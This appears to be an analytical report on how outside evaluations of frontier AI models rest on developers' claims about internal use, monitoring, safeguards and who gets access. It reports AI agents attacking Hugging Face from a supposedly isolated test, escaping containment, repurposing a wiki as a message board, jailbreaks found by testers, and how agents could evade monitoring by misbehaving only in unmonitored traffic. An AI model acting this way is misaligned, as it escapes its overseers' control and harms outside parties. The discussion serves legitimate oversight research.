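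The models being evaluated may not be on sale. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an 11-week METR study published in November 2026 traced the speed-up in Anthropic's research to unreleased models, including one that had finished training in July, about two months before Opus 5.5 was released. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

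### Who will get the model?

METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol don't state who will have access to the models or what safeguards customers will encounter. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the choice of threat models explains this. METR excluded misuse, persuasion, the effects of widespread use in society, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. It noted that the two dangers it studied could arise before a model is publicly deployed.

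METR was also making an inability argument, which depends little on the number of users. If OpenAI had sold GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to a hundred times as many customers, METR's conclusion about takeover risk could have stayed the same. But it would not have helped determine whether those customers could use the model to attack a power grid. The same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released to the public.

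METR didn't need a developer's release plans for the DeepSeek and Qwen models it tested without company involvement in 2025. Anyone could already download those models' weights, so METR could observe who had access. However, nobody inside the companies was answering its questions about internal use.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it is deploying the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, and with cyber safeguards about as robust as that model's. It also says it has chosen a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms. An outside evaluator judging the risk of cyber misuse would have to decide whether its conclusion covered only the temporary settings or also whatever replaced them.

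Access to Opus 5.5 was likely to change too. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that at launch Anthropic rerouted most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and planned to give broader access to more verified security professionals. This doesn't affect METR's finding on the automation of AI research, but it would matter a great deal to an evaluator who had called the risk of misuse low because ordinary users couldn't get the model's help with hacking.

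### What AISI could test

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes AISI's 2026 work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which dealt directly with misuse. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the strongest model it had tested on individual cyber tasks. The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

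OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests, with exceptions for users it had vetted. Anthropic had kept Mythos, a similarly capable model, from the general public. These decisions show that little can be inferred about risk from a model's cyber score without assuming how the model will be deployed.

AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards, and after six hours of expert work it found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works across many kinds of dangerous requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But AISI could not verify how well the final configuration worked.

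Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. As far as AISI's evidence goes, that is a fair description of the final safeguards, but the launch version was not necessarily as easy to break as the one AISI defeated. Hashim noted that the updated safeguards might be robust, and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts.

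AISI and METR handled an unverified statement differently. METR assumed that OpenAI's assurances were true and reached a risk conclusion on that basis. This gives readers an answer, but they have to remember that it depends on those assurances. AISI reported its findings and disclosed that it could not verify the final safeguards, which leaves readers to judge whether OpenAI's fix was good enough.

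Some evaluators' results don't depend on assumptions about deployment. A score on Scale AI's chemistry benchmark measures how well a model answers 600 questions, and that score is accurate regardless of who gets the model. But anyone who uses it to argue that a release is safe has to add assumptions about access and safeguards. Outsiders can't compare the American government centre's assumptions with AISI's or METR's, because the centre no longer publishes its research.

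The table lists the main deployment premises in these evaluations.

| Report | Deployment premise | Did the evaluator verify it? | Conclusion that rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 | Later models gain no important new affordances | It was a condition of the finding | Further incremental development is unlikely to lead to either main threat |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and some human oversight covers security-critical functions | No, METR assumed it | The model has not tampered with the evidence |
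| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Similar models were in internal use no more than about 60 days before release | METR guessed, then received confidential information from OpenAI | Time horizons will stay below 20 hours for six months |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI monitors internal use well enough to catch serious misconduct | Partly, from incidents OpenAI shared | OpenAI would probably detect catastrophic misalignment |
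| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic uses the model in its own research | It was part of the question | Full automation of AI research is improbable |
| AISI on GPT-5.5, as reported by Transformer | The final safeguards stop the jailbreak AISI found | No, AISI could not test the final configuration | OpenAI's case for a public release, not a finding by AISI |

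## What has been assumed about use inside the company, and did it hold?

Several of these premises concern models that the public could not yet use. An unreleased model may already be deployed, because a developer's own staff are often the first to use it. For example, a chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how much code the company's employees produce and marks Claude Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for release.

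### Why assess a model that nobody can buy?

In January 2025, METR argued for assessing internal use. It makes sense to crash-test cars and run clinical trials of medical devices before sale because the main danger is to the customer. An AI model can also endanger people outside the company before it is released, and METR described three ways this could happen.

Someone might steal the model's weights, or enough research secrets to build a similar model, and use them to do harm. Employees might misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model itself might pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research, copying its weights off the company's hardware or recruiting human supporters. It could do some of this during training, before an evaluator has a finished model to test.

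Different statements by the developer matter for different risks. To assess the risk of theft, an evaluator has to know how well the company protects the weights. For misuse by staff, the evaluator has to know which employees have access and whether anyone reviews what they do, and for the model's own actions, what the model is permitted to do and how it is monitored. A promise about which customers will get the model doesn't help with any of these.

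METR still thought that testing before release was probably necessary. But it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to disclose more about how they used unreleased models. It conceded that keeping a model secret gives it some protection from theft, but secrecy also exposes people to a risk they don't know about.

Internal use is arguably less risky than public use because it is smaller, better monitored and easier to stop. A company has thousands of employees instead of millions of customers. It knows who they are, can log what they do with the model, and can switch the model off without cutting off paying customers. METR accepted part of this argument in a footnote, saying that ending internal use ends the risks from that use. The risk of theft remains because the company still has the weights.

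Internal use involves fewer people than customer use, but it may not involve less work. Many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Staff may also run newer models with fewer safeguards than customers get, on systems that hold the company's code and weights. Whether internal use is better monitored and easier to stop depends on the company, and events in 2026 provided some evidence on both points.

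### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It assesses companies instead of individual models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals, regardless of when companies release models.

The threat model is a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment could begin on a developer's own servers, using an unreleased model.

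Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used AI, how they monitored that use, and the pace of progress. METR ran its own evaluations on the internal models and some public ones. It also drew on system cards and a METR staff member's three-week attack on part of Anthropic's monitoring.

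METR sorted the evidence by what harmful actions agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether the attempts could succeed given the company's safeguards (opportunity). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but that they did not have the means to make one robust enough to survive strong security and monitoring.

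METR could learn about the models' means by testing them, and it could look for signs of motive in the tests and the models' raw reasoning. Opportunity depends on each company's internal safeguards, and METR had to rely much more on what the companies told it about those. Anthropic was the only company where one of METR's own people had tried to defeat the monitoring.

According to a progress report by METR (2026), the staff member standing in for an AI model in that attack got past the monitors with modest effort. METR still thought that current models would find this very hard, because monitoring would almost immediately catch an attacker if it also covered their notes and brainstorming. This reassurance therefore depends on two other premises, that the developer monitors the model's reasoning and that the reasoning reveals what the model is planning.

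The finding about robustness seems to depend less on what the companies said, since it rests on what the AI systems are able to do. But robustness also depends on the safeguards a rogue deployment faces. If a company's monitoring were much weaker than it described, even a clumsy rogue deployment might last a long time.

The four companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. However, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and readers might never have learned that it had taken part. Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR explicitly noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected some of its decisions, such as how hard to push back on redactions, but it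 stood by its conclusions.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months, so the reassuring part of its conclusion was unlikely to hold for long, even if every company had described its safeguards accurately and kept them unchanged. METR tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from outside systems. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026).

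The statement that a test environment is isolated is an assumption about internal deployment, and in this case it was false. An evaluator who accepted it would have misjudged what the agents could reach, even with accurate scores for their hacking skill.

The incident is also evidence about how quickly a developer will notice serious misconduct. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Less than a month earlier, METR had reasoned that OpenAI would probably catch catastrophic misalignment in GPT-5.6 Sol because of its monitoring and its record of reporting incidents.

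The delay weakens that inference but does not refute it. This was one case in a test environment, where a company may monitor agents differently from those its staff use every day. OpenAI did trace the attack to its agents within nine days of the start, but that is a long time to miss 700 agents attacking another company.

The attack only loosely fits METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI knew the agents were running, though it had not authorised what they did. Mother Jones cites the attack as an example of models putting a good score ahead of what their designers wanted. An evaluator looking only for agents whose goal is to escape human control could miss this sort of danger.

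The attack also does not contradict the Frontier Risk Report, because METR had found small rogue deployments plausible in the spring and had expected the danger to grow. The attack is better evidence against the general claim that developers can be relied on to contain a model before release.

*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another incident, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before disclosing it, so outsiders can't assume that a developer's public list of incidents is up to date. The delay doesn't show that METR's information was incomplete, because OpenAI may have told METR in confidence.

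Moody also describes agents evading containment during a security evaluation by AISI, a government institute with no product to sell and good reason to isolate its tests properly. If isolation can fail there too, evaluators should check it even when they have no reason to doubt the developer's honesty.

In July, OpenAI also paused internal use of a long-horizon model (one built to work on a task for a long time with little supervision), and it later restricted that use. The pause supports the claim that internal use is easy to stop, at least when the company wants to. But a company can only pause use that has already begun, and it decides when to resume. An evaluator whose conclusion assumes that a model is on hold therefore needs to know when use resumes.

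### How much of OpenAI's internal use could be monitored?

METR's public summary for GPT-5.6 Sol relied on only a general description of OpenAI's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research employees tested the monitoring from 21 July to 11 August and produced a more precise estimate. CNA reported that they estimated about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as capable was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities they found in its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

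Traffic is "eligible" if the monitoring system could cover it. The system might still not examine a particular action, or might examine it and fail to detect a problem. So 94% is not the share of misconduct that OpenAI would catch, even at the optimistic end of the estimate.

The range is also wider than it looks. The share of traffic that monitoring could not cover was between 6% and 25%, and the higher figure is about four times the lower. How much this matters depends on how good the monitoring is where it does apply. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at serious misconduct, spread evenly over all the traffic:

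| Share of attempts caught in eligible traffic | Attempts missed if 94% is eligible | Attempts missed if 75% is eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 250 |
| 90% | 154 | 325 |
| 50% | 530 | 625 |

If the system detects every attempt in the traffic it can monitor, the number of missed attempts differs by a factor of about four. If it detects only half of them, the number differs by less than a fifth, because most of the missed attempts are in traffic it can monitor. In that case, improving detection would help more than extending monitoring to more traffic.

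Attempts might not be spread evenly, though. If an agent could tell which traffic was ineligible and misbehaved only there, it would have almost no chance of being caught, whether the gap was 6% or 25%. Current models may be unable to do this reliably, but an evaluator who relies on the coverage figure has to assume they can't.

This estimate does not clearly show that OpenAI's monitoring was worse than METR had assumed in June. METR had said that OpenAI monitored its internal use extensively, which is hard to prove false because "extensively" could describe either 75% or 94%. The review also began the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, so the estimate may not describe the monitoring as it was in June.

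### Anthropic's models of 15 July

An important question at Anthropic was how much the company's own models were speeding up its research. Anthropic's second general risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covered February to July. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating for the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Its best task-based tests had become saturated: models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be very informative.

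METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report with very different access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument held together but not whether Anthropic had described its internal use correctly. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

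METR also had extensive non-public data for the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

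METR's two judgements are compatible. An early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high, so a company can cross it while the risk is still low. The premise that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold wasn't critical to METR's conclusion about the July models, but it mattered a great deal for deciding whether Anthropic should already have had the stronger protections in place.

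The private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed plausible.

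METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is below two, but no available measurement is precise enough to make the difference meaningful. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This was apparent to an outside evaluator with access to both versions, but not to readers of the public report.

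### How the finding fell behind

For its companion assessment of newer models, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, did about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Indian Express reported that the assessment covered the unreleased model that finished training in July, one that finished in August or September, and another that finished in September or October.

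METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about 2 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

At that pace, a finding about the July models goes out of date quickly. METR published its agreement with Anthropic's "low" rating 113 days after 15 July. If progress was twice as fast as before, those 113 days brought about seven months of progress at the old pace. If it was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, they brought roughly five to eleven months. When METR published, Anthropic had at least two newer models that the finding did not cover.

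This could happen without Anthropic releasing any of those newer models, because staff could use them on research, and the risk from automated research depends mostly on that use. So a rule that required a new assessment only before a public release would not have covered the change. The finding about the July models could still be true, but readers could infer little from it about the risk in November.

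The companion assessment did not show that the risk was no longer low. Faster progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work, and METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But in interviews with researchers, METR found "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

Evidence from one company may not apply to another, either. OpenAI's published research, which used a metric similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in the rate at which the company's models were improving, according to Mother Jones. An evaluator who took Anthropic's pace as typical might be wrong about OpenAI, but wrongly assuming that Anthropic matched OpenAI's pace would be more dangerous.

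### What the redactions hide

Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR was able to freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers have some idea of what is missing.

Readers can examine the main benchmark estimate fairly well. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. This is good evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, but weaker evidence that its pace doubled.

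It is much harder to check how far AI caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but called this substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the number. Rodriguez notes that METR admitted readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That figure came from informal polls and interviews. If it were accurate and nothing else limited research, one might expect progress to have more than doubled. Either staff overestimated the benefit, or something else was limiting progress, or both.

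METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. But according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't judge for themselves whether the twofold acceleration is likely to level off or keep growing.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious reason to withhold research methods from the public, but a weaker one for withholding them from a second independent evaluator, who could check METR's reasoning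 under a confidentiality agreement without publishing the details.

### What can an evaluator inside the company verify?

Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff members "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. McCandlish said this arrangement is separate from the work behind the November assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also supported the idea of embedded evaluators, who work inside a company while employed by someone else.

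People with such access could check many statements METR once had to take on trust, including OpenAI's assurance about human oversight of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's security-critical work. They could inspect a model's permissions, read logs, interview staff and try to get past the monitoring. They could also compare what a company writes in private with what it tells the public, as METR did with the August report.

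Verifying that something is absent is harder. To confirm that no team is running a powerful model without monitoring, an evaluator would need a complete record of every model in use, which the company would have to supply. Even after three weeks of work on OpenAI's monitoring, the two reviewers could only narrow the share of eligible traffic to between 75% and 94%.

The evaluator's independence matters too. METR said none of its employees had equity in Anthropic at the time of the assessment. But one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, according to Mother Jones. Under METR's updated policy, that person would now have to withdraw from the work. METR had also acknowledged in May that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The job offer and social ties are a good reason to want more than one evaluator, though they don't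 show that anyone softened a conclusion.

Other statements are promises about the future, which an evaluator can't verify in advance, however much access it has. An embedded evaluator could check that OpenAI has fixed a vulnerability, but not that a later software change won't bring it back. It could see how well Anthropic protects its weights today, but would have to wait to see whether the company adds stronger protections on time. An evaluator that stays embedded can keep checking, and might learn of a broken promise in days instead of months.

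This works only while the company keeps the evaluator inside and allows it to speak. Companies still largely decide who gets access, although legal requirements for independent audits are beginning to take shape. Under terms like those of the November assessment, an embedded evaluator could say that an earlier conclusion no longer held, but the company could still redact the evidence for that change.

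## When was access widened after an evaluation?

Outsiders can rarely see when a company changes how its own staff use a model, but companies usually announce when they give a model to more customers. Readers can then compare what evaluators concluded with who got the model later. It also matters whether the new customers got the model that the evaluator tested, because developers often widen access by releasing a successor or a version with different safeguards.

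### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to a few partners, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Its own staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Anthropic explained in the system card that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, which would help attackers as well as defenders if everyone had it. It added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction.

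AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports what the model could do, which does not depend on how many people have access to it. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had a way into the network. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders.

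One of Anthropic's own conclusions did depend on access. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from the model acting against its developer's wishes at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It left out every route to harm through outside use because the model was not generally available. By contrast, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone. Readers could therefore tell in April that the first conclusion would need more work before a public release.

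The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group on a private Discord channel got around the restriction on Mythos Preview on launch day by guessing the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group made its guess using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating the claim and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems.

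A few intruders can pose more risk than thousands of vetted users. Suppose one in a million vetted users and one in a hundred intruders would attempt some harm in a year. The expected number of attempts is then 0.005 from 5,000 vetted users and 0.1 from ten intruders, which is twenty times as many. The reported group apparently did no damage, but an evaluator who had relied on Anthropic's vetting would have been wrong about who had access to the model.

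Some partners probably also had the model before the public knew about it. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that partners got access well before 7 April, when Anthropic published its discussion of the risks. The post cites partners' testimonials in the launch announcement. These suggest that some partners had already tried the model, but don't show how long they had been using it.

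Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This widened access, since the new organisations joined a programme built around the same model. AISI published new results in May, though it did so because it had a newer version to test. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reports that this version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. The earlier version had never completed the industrial attack. Evaluators can't assume that a model with the same name stays unchanged during a limited release.

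### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of a new model, with the same weights and different safeguards. The new model is separate from Mythos Preview, and partners who had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5.

In June, Anthropic gave the public Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview with extra safeguards, rather than Mythos Preview itself. AISI found that Mythos 5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on its hacking tests. The release followed a plan Anthropic had announced in April, when it said it hoped to release this level of capability to all users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

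Fable 5's main new safeguard against hacking uses a small detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags suspicious requests. A separate AI model then decides whether to block them. In Anthropic's own apps, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that was already public. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8.

If that is right, the public release added little risk of cyberattacks even though the number of users rose enormously. Those users already had Opus 4.8, so the added risk depends on how much more Fable 5 could help an attacker, and that depends on whether the safeguards hold.

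AISI had the final launch version of these safeguards but not enough time to finish testing them before Anthropic released the model, and it called its results interim. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to carry out a whole one. With GPT-5.5, AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration.

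Anthropic also cited a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for defeating the safeguards. It had produced no universal jailbreak in roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Most of that effort, about 100,000 attempts, targeted Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Testers made only 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself, all unsuccessful, and they could not use the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks. This is decent evidence that casual attackers would fail, but much weaker evidence about a well-equipped group.

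Public access also meant that Anthropic had to consider two routes to harm that it had left out in April. The model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to try either. It noted that its terms of service don't allow other developers to use the model for such research, and that new classifiers made the model less useful to them. However, it rated monitoring as only a weak protection, because Anthropic sees much less of what happens at its customers than inside its own company.

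Anthropic's overall rating of this risk stayed at "very low", although the rating in the summary at the front of the same system card is "low". Anthropic had written down in April why it was leaving out external use, so it was easy to see in June what the new assessment had to cover.

Anthropic still called the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. For the time being, it sent most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The higher risk estimate doesn't show that Anthropic had been wrong in April about releasing Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 was a different model, which one panel of outside experts found more capable, and Anthropic had also rewritten its definition of the relevant threshold.

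METR tested an early copy of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests, and it relied partly on information from Anthropic. But its conclusion did not depend on who, if anyone, would get the model.

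Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended all outside access to both models on 12 June, three days after their launch, following a US government export-control directive. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval, and eventually made both models available again. If an evaluator had asked on 9 June who would have the model a week later, the company would probably have given a sincere answer that turned out to be wrong.

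Access to the restricted models has since become more systematic. In September, Anthropic kept the same division, with Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards. By late November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Security teams could also apply to use the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5, as Anthropic had planned when it released that model. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 does not give the number of approved organisations. An evaluator who relied in June on access being limited to "a small number of trusted partners" would now have to ask how many there are and whether Anthropic still vets them as carefully.

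### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. The US government had approved each of the about 20 partners that got the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had started small at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks.

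METR published its evaluation at the start of the preview but did not mention the preview in it. The evaluation's two main conclusions were about capability, so METR would have had no reason to change them if OpenAI had released Sol to everyone that day.

METR based its reassurance about misalignment partly on OpenAI's monitoring of internal use. A developer can't monitor a customer's systems in the same way, as Anthropic acknowledged for Fable 5. METR didn't claim that its reassurance covered customers' use, so it can't be relied on for that now that Sol is public.

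OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. METR's post has no note about the public release, and none was needed for its conclusions to hold. But if an evaluator had called the risk of misuse low because only 20 organisations had Sol, that finding would have been out of date within two weeks.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have relied much on the preview to argue that the model was safe. In the preview's system card, it rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk and for biological and chemical risk, and said that its safeguards sufficiently minimised those risks. It had used its own models to search for universal jailbreaks, which took more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. People outside the company were also trying to break the safeguards, and OpenAI said they would continue during the preview.

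OpenAI also wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work, so that it could reduce unnecessary blocks and delays before the wider release. The public may therefore have got safeguards that were stricter in some places and looser in others than those partners first encountered.

By the public release, the GPT-5.6 system card also covered evaluations by AISI. OpenAI lists one on alignment and one on how well people can monitor the model. Like METR's main conclusions, these deal with properties of the model itself, so having more customers would not by itself make them wrong.

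### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and said that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it over the following days. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

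OpenAI's own "Critical" rating was about capability, so it would apply regardless of how many people had the model. But the argument that a release was still acceptable depended on the assumption that the general public would not get the advanced functions.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the access tier for advanced security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that all approved Daybreak Red customers will get it over the following weeks. OpenAI gave all of those customers an older model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, on the same day. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, OpenAI limited initial access to GPT-6 Cyber because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands.

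GPT-6 Cyber differs from Astra in its training as well as its safeguards. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI trained this version of Astra for authorised vulnerability research. It scored 48.5% in a test of exploiting known flaws, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. An evaluator of Astra would have to test GPT-6 Cyber separately, because the extra training may have changed what it can do and how it behaves. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, share the same weights, so tests of the underlying model apply to both.

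The new model came with new safeguards. OpenAI monitors for cyber misuse, checks whether the model's behaviour fits the user's permissions, and limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. By default, customers can reach the API only from approved networks, which should make a stolen password less useful. A similar restriction might have stopped the group that reportedly got into Mythos Preview by guessing.

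OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that the company also trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. In graded runs without safety instructions, the new model overstepped its limits 0.07% of the time, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. This is encouraging about accidents, such as an agent attacking a system that its user never meant to test. It is weak evidence about deliberate misuse, since an approved customer with bad intentions could set the wrong limits. International Business Times notes that independent verification of OpenAI's results is limited so far.

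### Two older cases

In February 2025, OpenAI published a system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI said it would offer the underlying model only in ChatGPT while it reconsidered how to assess the risk of AI persuading people. It would not yet let other companies build the model into their own products through its programming interface. OpenAI thought the model was too slow and expensive to be a good tool for mass disinformation, but it wanted to study dangers such as personalised persuasion first.

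OpenAI itself assessed the risk and set the limit on access, and no outside evaluator seems to have relied on that limit. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and said it would address it in other ways, such as through its usage rules. It released deep research models in its API on 26 June 2025, four months after the system card.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new assessment of persuasion with that release. It may have done one privately, or decided that the question no longer justified the restriction. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI had never said what result would be good enough for it to lift the restriction.

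Meta lost control of access to LLaMA, a family of language models that it released in February 2023. Meta approved researchers case by case and gave them the weights under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded or add safeguards to them. Meta's published tests for bias, toxic language and false statements were still accurate, but access could no longer be limited to approved researchers.

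### What kind of widening was it?

These changes call for different responses from an evaluator, so it helps to sort them by what the developer did.

| Change | Kind of widening | Did customers get the model the evaluators had tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to the public Fable 5 | Planned, with new safeguards and a new assessment | No, a successor, which AISI and METR tested separately |
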